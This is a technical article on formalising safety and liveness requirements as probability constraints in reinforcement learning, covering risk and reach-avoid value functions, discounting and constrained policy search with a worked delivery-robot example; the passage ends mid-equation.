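# Safety and liveness requirements as probability constraints in reinforcement learning

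## Safety, liveness and Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, a training procedure adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Some requirements are hard to express as a total reward. These include safety requirements, that something never happens, and liveness requirements, that something eventually happens. For example, a delivery robot should never fall down the stairs, and it should eventually deliver the parcel.

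When outcomes are partly random, as when wheels slip or people step out of doorways, an agent usually can't guarantee safety or liveness. The common remedy is to train the agent under two limits, a maximum probability of disaster and a minimum probability of success. Defining these limits exactly requires some theory of random processes and some theory of programs, which provides the definitions of safety and liveness.

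### Two kinds of requirement

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" for programs in which several processes run at once. Such processes can interleave in too many ways to test exhaustively, so Lamport wanted proofs. He defined a safety property as one "which states that something will not happen", and a liveness property as one which states that something must happen. In his main example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size while another takes them out, and a safety property is that no process ever writes to a full buffer or reads from an empty one. An example of a liveness property is that a program halts when its input is correct. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) explains that he was generalising two older notions, "never halts with a wrong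 answer" and "halts", because few of the programs he cared about were supposed to halt.

The exact definition of liveness came eight years later. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on; if the system stops, its last state simply repeats for ever. A property is a set of runs, namely those that satisfy it. A prefix is the first n states of a run, for some finite n. Then:

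- P is a **safety property** if every run outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a **liveness property** if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that lies in P.

"Never enter a bad state" is a safety property because a run that violates it does so at a particular step, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. "Eventually reach the goal" is a liveness property because the next state could still be the goal, however long the robot has taken. Alpern and Schneider point out that, unlike the bad thing in a safety property, the good thing in a liveness property need not happen at an identifiable moment. For example, no single step fulfils the liveness property "make progress infinitely often".

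A finite stretch of behaviour cannot break a liveness requirement, even if it ends in an absorbing bad state, meaning one that the robot never leaves. A robot that has fallen down the stairs may never deliver anything, but the definition of liveness quantifies over all sequences of states, including those the system could never produce. Lamport (2019) stresses this point in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* and names the condition that the staircase example fails. If S is a safety property describing the rules by which the system moves, and L is a liveness property requiring eventual success, the pair is *machine closed* when every finite sequence that obeys S has a continuation that obeys both. Lamport advises people who write system specifications to keep them machine closed. A robot that can get stuck in a bad state fails this condition because it can obey S and still reach a point from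 which success is impossible. This is the usual situation in the problems that follow, which is why safety and liveness have to be considered together.

Safety and liveness also have to be considered together because safety is easy to satisfy on its own. In the tutorial text *Session 9 Liveness*, Lamport gives the example of mutual exclusion, which requires that two processes are never in their critical sections (code reserved for one process at a time) simultaneously. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section meets this requirement trivially.

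Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, let S be the set of runs with no fatal prefix, meaning a prefix after which P can no longer be satisfied. S contains P and is a safety property by construction. Let L contain all the runs in P and all the runs outside S. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence of states has a continuation in L. If some continuation of the sequence is in P, that continuation is also in L. Otherwise the sequence is a fatal prefix, so all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L. The runs in both S and L are exactly those in P, so P is the conjunction of the two.

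Alpern and Schneider also show that, as long as there is more than one state, every property is the conjunction of two *liveness* properties, so the existence of a split into safety and liveness proves little by itself. The distinction is useful because the two kinds of property call for different proofs. One proves safety by finding a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, and liveness by finding a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) extends the decomposition to properties that give each run a number, such as an average response time, instead of a yes or no.

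### A deadline changes the kind of requirement

"Eventually reach the goal" is a liveness property, but adding a deadline, as in "reach the goal within 30 steps", makes it a safety property. If a run has not reached the goal after 30 steps, it has failed, and no continuation can change that. This meets the definition of safety even though the requirement describes something good happening. Lamport's example in the tutorial is a program that must finish, which is a liveness property unless the program must finish within a set time, even a billion years. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) made the same observation about systems with clocks, where a promise to respond within a certain time has many of the characteristics of safety.

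The difference between requirements with and without a deadline matters for reinforcement learning because training nearly always uses episodes of fixed length. If the simulator stops after 30 steps and records a failure, it is testing the requirement with a deadline, even if the designer specified one without. For any policy, the probability of reaching the goal within 30 steps is at most the probability of ever reaching it, and the same holds for entering a bad state. Short episodes can therefore underestimate both the chance of eventual success and the chance of eventually entering a bad state.

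A deadline also enlarges the state space. In the retrospective, Lamport notes that adding variables to a system can turn any safety property into an invariant, a condition on single states. For a 30-step deadline, the extra variable is a step counter, and the forbidden states are those in which the counter reads 30 and the agent has not reached the goal. The counter has to be part of the state, so a robot with 100 positions now has 3,100 states, one for each combination of position and counter reading from 0 to 30.

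Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2012) argue that designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within some bound I haven't worked out", and that they often find success without any bound on the wait unacceptable. Lamport defends the unbounded version on practical grounds, because it is easier to prove and a program that never finishes would also miss any deadline. A requirement can also have a deadline that its wording doesn't mention. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) describes a delivery agent that crosses a narrow bridge. It must not push anyone into the river, which is a safety requirement, and it must rescue people who have fallen in, which sounds like liveness. But people in the water drown after a short period, so the rescue has to happen in time, which makes it a safety property by definition. Dargasz nonetheless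 treats the rescue as a task for the agent to learn and the ban on pushing as a constraint to enforce. This is reasonable, because whether a requirement is formally a safety property does not determine how best to train for it.

### Reaching the goal and avoiding bad states

Designers most often want an agent to reach the goal without first entering a bad state. This requirement combines a safety property, that no bad state occurs before the goal, with a liveness property, that the goal is eventually reached. The combination is not a safety property, because a robot that waits forever violates it even though no finite part of its run shows the violation. It is not a liveness property either, because a robot that enters a bad state before the goal has violated it permanently. Alpern and Schneider use this pattern, which they call "until", as their example of a property of neither kind. If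 the goal must be reached by a deadline, both parts are safety properties, and so is the whole requirement.

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) uses a closely related requirement. In its example, a spacecraft docking with another must eventually enter a square 0.7 metres wide around the target, and must never exceed a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. The paper's general definition forbids bad states for all time, including after the goal is reached. This difference does not matter if the run effectively ends at the goal, as it does for a robot that has handed over its parcel.

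### Markov decision processes

The standard model for assigning probabilities to safety and liveness requirements is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Each action in each state also has a reward r(s, a), with costs treated as negative rewards.

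A policy, written π, is a rule for picking actions. It may be random, in which case π(a | s) is the probability of picking action a in state s. The return of a run is the total of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes each later step count for less:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward at step 100 counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. Discounting keeps the total reward finite on infinite runs and favors earlier rewards over later ones. It suits money and energy but works less well for disasters, since a fall at step 100 is as bad as one at step 1.

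The value function V(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows the policy. Nobody has to add up infinite runs to compute it, because the value of a state depends on the values of its possible successors in a simple way:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · [ r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation. The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the agent might take and the states it might reach. Each state has one such equation, and if γ is below 1 and the number of states is finite, the equations together have exactly one solution. Most reinforcement learning methods estimate that solution from experience, moving V(s) slightly towards the right-hand side each time the agent visits s.

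A policy also determines how likely each kind of run is. Once the policy is fixed, the choice of actions is another source of chance, and the decision process becomes a Markov chain, which moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) sets out the standard construction. The probability that a run begins with a particular prefix is the product of the probabilities of the transitions in that prefix. These products determine a unique probability for every set of runs that can be built from prefixes by complements and countable unions. One such set contains the runs in which the agent enters a bad state at some point, because it is the union, over all finite prefixes that end in a bad state, of the runs that begin with that prefix. Another contains the runs in which the agent reaches the goal without first entering a bad state.

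### A delivery robot with three choices

For example, a robot has a parcel to deliver and chooses once, at the start, among three courses of action.

| Choice | Cost | Reaches the goal | Enters the bad state | Over after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 steps |
| Detour | 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 20 steps |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

The goal and the bad state are both absorbing, and costs add up without a discount. If the robot chooses between the shortcut and the detour by tossing a fair coin, it enters the bad state with probability ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.055 and reaches the goal with probability 0.945. A deadline of 30 steps changes neither number, since both routes end by then. A deadline of 10 steps would reduce the detour's chance of success to zero.

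### From every run to a probability

In the theory of programs, a system satisfies a property when *all* its runs do. Mandal and colleagues ask for this, which makes sense in their setting because the spacecraft's current state and thrust determine its next state, with no randomness. Even so, they found the proofs hard to get. They verified liveness for a learned controller only after shrinking the region of starting positions from a radius of 150 metres to 5 metres, and several of the other verification methods they tried failed on the problem.

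Under the same standard, a requirement that no run may enter the bad state leaves the robot only the choice of staying put, because the shortcut and the detour each have some runs that end there. A requirement that every run must reach the goal rules out all three choices. The standard is too strict even when nothing dangerous is involved. For example, if a fair coin is tossed forever, "heads eventually comes up" is false only on the all-tails run. That run has probability zero, so it is not a sensible reason to reject the coin.

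The requirement then limits the probability of bad or good runs instead of applying to every run. The designer can choose a permitted risk δ and require that the probability of entering a bad state be at most δ, choose a required success p and require that the probability of reaching the goal safely be at least p, or do both. Katoen and colleagues studied how the distinction between safety and liveness applies to such requirements. They consider the tree of possible runs, with a probability on each branch, and ask whether examining it to a finite depth is enough to detect a violation. Using 0.5 as the threshold, they found that an upper limit on the probability of something bad is still a safety property. If the true risk exceeds the limit, then at some finite depth the total probability of the branches that have already reached a bad state also exceeds it.

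Requiring the probability of reaching a bad state to be at most 0.5 is a safety property, but requiring it to be less than 0.5 is not. A counterexample is a chain that at each step stays where it is with probability 0.2, enters the bad state with probability 0.4, and otherwise moves permanently to a harmless state. The risk is 0.4 after one step, 0.48 after two and 0.496 after three, and it approaches 0.5 without reaching it at any finite depth. A lower limit on the probability of eventually reaching a goal is a liveness property. A lower limit on the probability of reaching the goal *safely* is neither a safety nor a liveness property, as expected, since reaching a goal safely combines both kinds of requirement.

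### Why a penalty leaves the risk unknown

One objection to this approach is that we could instead give the agent a large negative reward for entering the bad state and train it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

With a penalty of size C, the robot's expected return is −1 − 0.1·C for the shortcut, −5 − 0.01·C for the detour and 0 for staying put. Staying put is perfectly safe but useless, yet it has the highest expected return whatever the value of C. Raising the penalty only increases its lead over the other two options.

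The natural fix is to add a bonus for delivering the parcel, say 20. The shortcut is then worth 17 − 0.1·C and the detour 14.8 − 0.01·C. If the penalty is below about 24.4, the best policy is the shortcut, with a 10% risk. Between 24.4 and 1,480, it is the detour, with a 1% risk. Above 1,480, it is to stand still again. A designer who wants the parcel delivered with a risk of no more than 5% therefore needs a penalty between 24.4 and 1,480. But calculating that range requires knowing the probabilities that the robot was supposed to learn about, and the range would change with a different bonus or a slightly lower reward for the detour.

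One can't recover the risk from the value function afterwards either. In the version without a bonus, with C set to 100, the shortcut has a value of −11, which combines a cost of 1 with a 10% risk of incurring C. A completely safe route with a cost of 11 would have the same value, because the value function adds cost and danger together using a weight that the designer made up. Measuring the danger requires a separate risk value function (ρ) that records only the probability of ever entering a bad state.

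## Measuring the probability of reaching a bad state

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) shows how to choose a signal whose expected total is the probability of ever entering a bad state. This makes the probability a value function, so existing reinforcement learning methods can estimate it from experience, without a model of the environment.

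### A signal paid once

Geibel and Wysotzki leave the ordinary reward alone and add a second signal beside it. They also add an extra absorbing state, written η. Bad states end the episode: whatever the agent does in one, its next state is η. The second signal, g, follows a short rule:

- g = 1 on the step from a bad state to η
- g = 0 on every other step

The risk value function is the expected total of this signal under a given policy, with no discount:

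ρ(s) = E[ g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

ρ(s) is the probability of ever entering a bad state from s because the total reward of a run is 1 if it enters a bad state and 0 if it doesn't. When a run enters a bad state, the next step leads to η and gives a reward of 1. The agent then stays in η forever and receives no further reward, so the total is 1. A run that never enters a bad state receives no reward, so its total is 0. The expected total is therefore the probability that a run from s enters a bad state.

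The extra state lets the signal be 1 exactly once, on the step that leaves the bad state, even if the run starts there. A run's total is therefore at most 1 and stays finite without a discount. If the bad state were absorbing and the signal were 1 on every step spent there, a single fall down the stairs would produce an infinite total. Giving the signal on arrival would avoid that, but a run that starts in a bad state would then have a total of 0 even though its risk is 1.

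### The Bellman equation and the learning rule

The risk obeys a Bellman equation that is simpler than the one for reward:

- ρ(s) = 1 if s is a bad state
- ρ(s) = 0 if s is the goal or η
- ρ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · ρ(s′) in every other state

The last line has no reward term, so the risk of an ordinary state is the average risk of the states that may follow it.

For the delivery robot, suppose that the outcome of each route is random and is determined on its last step. One step before the end of the shortcut, the risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The start has only this one successor on the shortcut, so its risk is also 0.1. One step before the end of the detour, the risk is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and it is the same at the start, 19 steps earlier. The length of the route does not affect the risk. If the robot stays put, the only successor of the start is the start itself,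 and the equation reduces to ρ = ρ, which any number satisfies. But the risk is defined as the expected total of the signal, which is always 0 in this case, so the risk is 0, the smallest non-negative solution.

An agent that has to choose between actions needs the risk of each one. Geibel and Wysotzki write this as a function of state and action: ρ(s, a) is the probability of entering a bad state if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. At the robot's starting point the three values are 0.1, 0.01 and 0. They learn the function by Q-learning, a standard method that corrects the value of a state and action after each step of experience. When action a leads from s to s′ with signal g, the update is

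ρ(s, a) ← (1 − α) · ρ(s, a) + α · [ g + ρ(s′, a′) ]

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, and a′ is the action the agent currently prefers in s′. The transition probabilities do not appear because the agent samples transitions by acting.

Estimating the probability of a rare event by sampling takes many trials. If the true risk of a fall on the detour is 0.01, then 100 trips contain no fall with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, in which case an estimate that started at 0 would still be 0. Estimating that risk with a standard error of 0.002 takes about 2,500 trips, of which about 25 end at the bottom of the stairs. Later methods try to collect these failures where they do little harm. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach et al., 2020) uses a practice environment in which failures are tolerable, and *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) starts from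 recorded examples of violations, which people can produce under supervision.

### Episodes that continue after a violation

A fall down the stairs ends the delivery, but many other violations do not. A robot that strays into a restricted corridor can leave and still deliver its parcel. If the signal were 1 at every step in the corridor, its expected total would be the expected number of steps spent there, not the probability of entering. Suppose one policy enters the corridor with probability 0.1 and then spends five steps in it on average, while another enters with probability 0.4 and leaves after one step. The expected totals are 0.5 and 0.4, so the second policy looks safer although it is four times as likely to break the rule.

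*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) adds a yes/no flag x to the state so that only the first visit to a bad state counts. The flag starts at 1, changes to 0 after that visit, and never changes back. The signal is 1 when the agent is in a bad state and the flag is still 1, and 0 otherwise. A run that visits bad states fifty times therefore has a total signal of 1, and the expected total is the probability of reaching a bad state.

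The flag has to be part of the state because the position alone does not determine whether the next violation counts. Its next value depends only on its present value and the present position, so the pair (s, x) still has the Markov property, meaning that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The Bellman equation becomes

ρ(s, x) = x · bad(s) + Σₐ π(a | s, x) · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · ρ(s′, x′)

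where bad(s) is 1 in a bad state and 0 elsewhere, and x′ is the flag after the update. In principle this doubles the number of states. In practice the learner can ignore half of them, because ρ(s, 0) is 0 everywhere: once a violation has happened, no further signal can follow. In Huh and Yang's own learning procedure, the environment restarts after every violation, which amounts to ending the episode as Geibel and Wysotzki do.

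An optimal policy may still need to know whether the run has stayed safe so far, as Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) show in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, which uses the same flag for tasks of fixed length. This is because after the first violation the probability of a violation is 1 whatever the agent does, so limiting that probability gives the agent no reason to avoid further violations. That is harmless if the violation is a crash, but it doesn't match what people want from a heating system. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, comparing an airliner that crashes with a building that is at 26 °C in summer when it should be at 23 °C. For the building, it is probably better to limit the expected number of hours outside the temperature range.

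### What a discount does to the risk

The undiscounted risk suits tasks that end. A robot that runs indefinitely, with a 0.1% chance of falling at every step, has a 63% chance of falling within 1,000 steps and a 99.3% chance within 5,000. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe over an infinite run is zero. Every policy then has a risk of 1, so the measure can't be used to compare them.

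One remedy is a deadline. Another, which most learning methods adopt for technical reasons as well, is to discount the risk signal. If the agent enters a bad state at step T, the signal then counts for γᵀ instead of 1:

ρ_γ(s) = E[ γᵀ ], where γᵀ counts as 0 on runs that never enter a bad state

For any γ below 1 this is at most the true risk, and the shortfall grows with the delay. For the robot, with the falls at steps 2 and 20:

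| Discount factor | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true risk) | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.99 | 0.098 | 0.0082 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.0012 |

With γ = 0.9, the detour appears 67 times safer than the shortcut, when it is 10 times safer. Discounting can also make a dangerous route appear to meet a safety limit. A route with a 30% chance of a fall at step 20 has a discounted risk of about 0.036, which is below a limit of 0.05.

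The discounted number ρ_γ is still an exact probability, but of entering a bad state before an imaginary random end to the episode. If the episode ends with probability 1 − γ after every step, independently of everything else, the chance that it is still running at step T is γᵀ. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) proves the corresponding statement for the probability of staying safe, and *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also interprets the discount factor as the probability that the episode continues. With γ = 0.99 the imaginary episode lasts 100 steps on average, so a designer can choose γ based on how long the robot will operate. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) warns that if the random end tends to come early, the event of interest may hardly ever happen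 before it.

As γ approaches 1, the discounted probability of reaching a state approaches the true one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives a short proof, based on the fact that γᵀ tends to 1 for every finite arrival time T and stays at 0 for runs that never arrive. If no episode is longer than N steps, the true risk is at most ρ_γ / γᴺ, so one can also correct for the discount directly. For N = 30 and γ = 0.99, γᴺ is about 0.74, so holding the discounted risk below 0.037 keeps the true risk below 0.05. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a correction of this kind for a related cost. Without such a correction, a policy may exceed the limit, but for a fixed episode length the possible excess shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ.

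People accept the distortion because discounting helps the estimates converge. Each application of the discounted Bellman equation multiplies the error in the estimates by at most γ, so repeated updates lead to a single answer from any starting guess. Without a discount, this isn't guaranteed, as the equation ρ = ρ for the stationary robot shows. Srinivasan and colleagues add that discounting also limits how far back in time the learner assigns blame for a failure.

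### Risk estimates from neural networks

A robot with a camera has far too many states for a table of risks. Srinivasan and colleagues and Thananjeyan and colleagues train a neural network instead, known as a safety critic, to output the risk of a given state and action. The equation is essentially the one from 2005. If c is 1 in a bad state and 0 elsewhere, then

ρ(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[ ρ(s′, a′) ]

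The factor 1 − c replaces the extra state η by cutting off everything after the first violation. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that with γ = 1 the result is the probability of a future violation. This holds for the equation's exact solution, which a trained network only approximates.

A risk value also depends on the agent's policy, so the choice of training data matters. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that if the critic learns from everything the agent has done, including its random early behaviour, a cautious action can look dangerous because reckless actions followed it in the data. They therefore train the critic on runs in which it has already blocked the riskier actions, so that its estimates reflect how the agent will behave later.

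*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure. This makes sense while an agent explores, but an output of 0.05 no longer means a 5% risk, so a numerical limit on the output no longer corresponds to the same limit on risk. *EigenSafe* (2025) raises a similar problem with critics from control theory that score how close a system comes to failure. These scores aren't tied to the actual probability of staying safe over a long period, so they can be inconsistent or make the robot overly cautious.

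### Raising the weight until the risk passes the limit

Once the risk has its own function, a designer can state the problem as a constrained MDP: maximise the ordinary value V while keeping ρ at or below the permitted risk δ. Geibel and Wysotzki look for a good deterministic policy for this problem with an algorithm that goes back to Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*. They combine the two functions into one score with a weight ξ:

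score = ξ · V − ρ

The agent keeps separate estimates of value and risk for every state and action, and updates both after each step. It always prefers the action with the highest combined score. A search determines the weight used to combine the two estimates.

1. Set ξ to 0, so that only the risk counts, and learn a policy with the lowest possible risk. If even this policy exceeds δ, the limit is impossible to meet.
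2. Raise ξ a little, which gives the ordinary value more say, and continue learning.
3. Stop when the risk passes δ, and keep the last policy that respected it.

In the version of the robot example with a delivery bonus of 20, the shortcut scores 17ξ − 0.1, the detour scores 14.8ξ − 0.01, and staying put scores 0. The search begins with the robot staying put. The detour has the highest score once ξ exceeds about 0.0007, and the shortcut does above about 0.041. The shortcut's risk of 0.1 exceeds the permitted 0.05, so the search goes back to the detour.

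Dividing the score by ξ gives V − ρ/ξ, which is the ordinary value with a penalty of 1/ξ for entering a bad state. The two turning points correspond to the penalties of 1,480 and 24.4 that bounded the workable range for this robot. Nobody has to calculate that range beforehand, because the agent measures its risk separately from its reward and the search can check whether the risk exceeds the limit. Without the bonus, the robot still stays put at every weight, as it did under every penalty.

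### The grid world and the feed tank

Geibel and Wysotzki first tried the algorithm on a 6 by 6 grid, where the agent slips with probability 0.21 when it tries to move. With a permitted risk of 0.13, the search arrived at a weight of 0.64. The policy with the lowest risk had a mean value of 0.442, only about 4% below the 0.46 reached by the policy with the highest value. The grid therefore illustrates the mechanism well but is a fairly easy test, since even a badly chosen weight would have reduced the value only slightly.

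The second problem, from chemical engineering, was to control a feed tank that collects liquid arriving at a randomly varying rate and passes it on to a distillation column. The column works best with a steady supply, so the controller should keep the outflow close to a specified rate. It also has to keep the tank within its limits, and these two aims conflict when the inflow is unusually high or low. Geibel and Wysotzki could compare their method with an earlier analytical one that had solved the problem under restrictive assumptions about the model. They measured the squared deviation from the specified outflow at two levels of constraint satisfaction.

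| Probability of keeping the constraints | Analytical method | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0123 | 0.00758 |
| 90% | 0.0484 | 0.02 |

The learned controller's deviation was 38% lower than the analytical controller's at the 80% level and 59% lower at the 90% level. Halving the permitted risk from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplied the deviation by 2.6 for the learned controller and by 3.9 for the analytical one. One tank is a narrow basis for comparing the two methods in general. Still, the learned controller did better than a method designed for this problem, and learning needs fewer assumptions. The permitted risks are also very high for anything dangerous. At a limit of one in a million, the agent would hardly ever encounter the event whose probability it had to learn.

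The tank also shows why the probability of a bad state is a better measure of danger here than the variance of the return, which many earlier approaches to risk used. The tank's return depends on the outflow, so a controller that holds the outflow at the specified rate, whatever happens to the level, has zero deviation on every run. Its average is perfect and its variance is zero, so it counts as risk-free under a measure based on variance, even when the tank overflows or runs dry. Similarly, the robot's shortcut has a cost of 1 whether or not the robot falls, so the variance of its cost is zero even though its risk is 10%.

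Adding a penalty C for the bad state doesn't make the variance of the return a good measure of the probability of reaching that state. If the agent enters the bad state with probability q and its other costs are fixed, the variance is C² · q · (1 − q). This is the same for a risk of 10% as for a risk of 90%, and it is zero when the agent is certain to enter the bad state, because variance measures only how unpredictable the outcome is.

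Geibel and Wysotzki also found that the state has to contain more information for the risk than for the reward. The controller chooses the outflow, so it can predict the deviation without the tank's level, but the risk of overflow depends on that level. If the state omits the level, the risk depends on the past inflows and outflows that produced it, and the Markov property fails for the risk even though it holds for the reward. Suppose a half-full tank has a risk of 0 and a nearly full one a risk of 0.4, and the two occur equally often and have the same state description. The learner will estimate a risk of about 0.2 for both, and the controller can't use that estimate to decide when to release more liquid. A state description that has worked well for an ordinary task may therefore need additions before anyone can trust the risk values computed from it.

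### Limits of the weighted search

Geibel and Wysotzki call their algorithm a heuristic, and it can't find some policies. Suppose the robot has another route with a value of 15 and a risk of 0.05. If the permitted risk is 0.05, this route is allowed and is slightly better than the detour. But its score beats the detour's only when ξ is above 0.2, and the shortcut's only when ξ is below 0.025. No weight meets both conditions, so the search goes from the detour to the shortcut without trying the new route. A policy that chose at random between the detour and the shortcut would do better than always taking either route the limit allows.

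They also concede that learning may oscillate. One possible cause is that the reward is discounted and the risk is not. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps from the start counts for about a third of its size there and for all of it once the agent reaches it, while the risk counts in full at both points. Switching to the action with the best score in the later state can therefore lower the score at the start. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses a related difficulty. It classes a state as safe if the current policy's risk from there is within the limit, so the set of safe states shifts whenever the policy changes.

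Finally, the algorithm isn't guaranteed in advance to find a good policy. The designer has to judge the final policy's risk from estimates that contain sampling error. The algorithm also doesn't enforce the risk limit during training. Every estimate of ρ comes from runs in which the agent was free to enter bad states, and the search ends by exceeding the permitted risk in order to locate the limit.

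## Measuring the probability of reaching the goal safely

A robot that never leaves its starting point has a risk of 0, the best possible value of ρ, and delivers nothing. Liveness therefore needs a value function of its own. The reach-avoid probability σ(s) is the probability that an agent starting in state s and following its policy reaches the goal without first entering a bad state. Its Bellman equation looks much like the one for risk:

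- σ(s) = 1 if s is the goal
- σ(s) = 0 if s is a bad state
- σ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · σ(s′) in every other state

For the delivery robot, σ at the start is 0.9 on the shortcut, 0.99 on the detour and 0 if it stays put. On the two routes σ equals 1 − ρ, because every run ends either at the goal or in the bad state. In general, 1 − σ − ρ is the probability that the agent never reaches either. For the robot that stays put this probability is 1, so its risk alone does not determine its chance of success.

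### Why the smallest solution is the right one

As with risk, any number satisfies the equation for a robot that stays put, and the correct value is the smallest non-negative solution, 0. The smallest non-negative solution is correct in every problem of this kind. This follows from comparing solutions with σₙ(s), the probability of reaching the goal safely from state s within n steps. σ₀ is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Averaging σₙ over successors gives σₙ₊₁, and σₙ rises to σ as n grows. Any non-negative solution v is at least as large as σ₀ in every state. Averaging preserves that order and leaves v unchanged, so v is at least as large as every σₙ, and therefore at least as large as σ.

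If we start the same procedure from 1 in every state except the bad ones, n rounds of averaging give the probability of avoiding bad states for n steps. As n grows, this probability converges to 1 − ρ, the probability of never reaching a bad state. This limit is the equation's largest solution with values between 0 and 1, and the smallest is the probability of reaching the goal safely.

The starting point matters in practice because reinforcement learning also works by repeated averaging. Temporal-difference learning, which includes Q-learning, moves the estimate for a state towards the estimate for the state that followed it. If all estimates start at 1, the estimate for standing still stays at 1. The estimates for the shortcut and the detour fall to 0.9 and 0.99 as deliveries fail, so the agent chooses to stand still, and more experience doesn't change this. Starting a table of estimates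 at 0 fixes the problem, but a neural network generalises between states, so updating the estimate for one state can move the estimate for another away from 0.

*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by considering only systems that, from every starting state, eventually enter either the goal or a bad state with probability 1. For these systems, the equation has a single solution. The paper also reports a test without a goal, in which Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, had to avoid falling for 500 steps. The training target was 0 after a fall and the next state's estimate otherwise, so no state had a fixed target of 1. The resulting network classed every state as unsafe, including the 23.6% of test states that were safe. An estimate of 0 for every state solves the equation used in this test,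 and no observation contradicts it.

Even with correct values, a robot that always picks an action with the highest value can fail to reach the goal. If it can choose again at every step, waiting one step and then taking the detour succeeds with probability 0.99, the same as taking the detour now. Because the two actions tie, the robot could choose to wait every time and never set off.

### Discounting makes slow success look like failure

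Multiplying the average in the last line of the equation by a discount factor γ below 1 removes both difficulties. For the stationary robot the equation becomes σ = γσ, which only 0 satisfies, and waiting for a step is now slightly worse than leaving at once. The discounted quantity is

σ_γ(s) = E[ γᵀ ], where T is the number of steps to the goal and γᵀ counts as 0 on runs that fail or never arrive

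For the robot this gives:

| Discount factor | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true probability) | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| 0.999 | 0.898 | 0.970 |
| 0.99 | 0.882 | 0.810 |
| 0.95 | 0.812 | 0.355 |

With γ = 0.95, the shortcut scores about 0.81 and the detour about 0.35, although the detour succeeds more often. The detour scores higher only when γ exceeds about 0.995.

Discounting the estimated risk can make an unsafe policy look safe, but here discounting lowers the estimated success, so it can only make the test too strict. Since σ_γ is never above σ, a policy whose discounted score reaches the required success probability p succeeds with at least that probability. However, good policies may fail the test. With p = 0.95, the detour passes only if γ is at least 0.998.

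In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) restate co-author Xue's theorem that if σ is strictly greater than p, some discount γ below 1 gives a discounted score of at least p. But nobody knows the right γ beforehand, because it depends on how long success takes. They also point out that the discounted equation is hard to learn from. Every estimate is 0 until the agent finds the goal, and an agent that also tries to save energy may settle near its starting point before finding it.

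### Distances instead of probabilities

Control theorists often ask a simpler question, which is whether the system can reach the goal safely at all, given that its state and action determine the next state exactly. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* answers this with two functions, usually distances. The goal margin ℓ(s) is positive outside the goal and zero or negative inside it. The danger margin h(s) is positive in bad states and zero or negative elsewhere. The score of a run is

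min over τ of max{ ℓ(s_τ), h(s₀), …, h(s_τ) }

Lower scores are better, and a score of zero or less means success. For example, suppose ℓ takes the values 3, 2, 1 and −1 along a run while h takes the values −2, −1, −0.5 and −2. Stopping at the last step gives max{−1, −0.5} = −0.5, so the run succeeds by a margin of 0.5. If the third value of h were 0.2 instead, the run would fail even though it reaches the goal, because no stopping time would give a score below 0.2.

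The best achievable score satisfies

V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ ℓ(s), minₐ V(s′) } }

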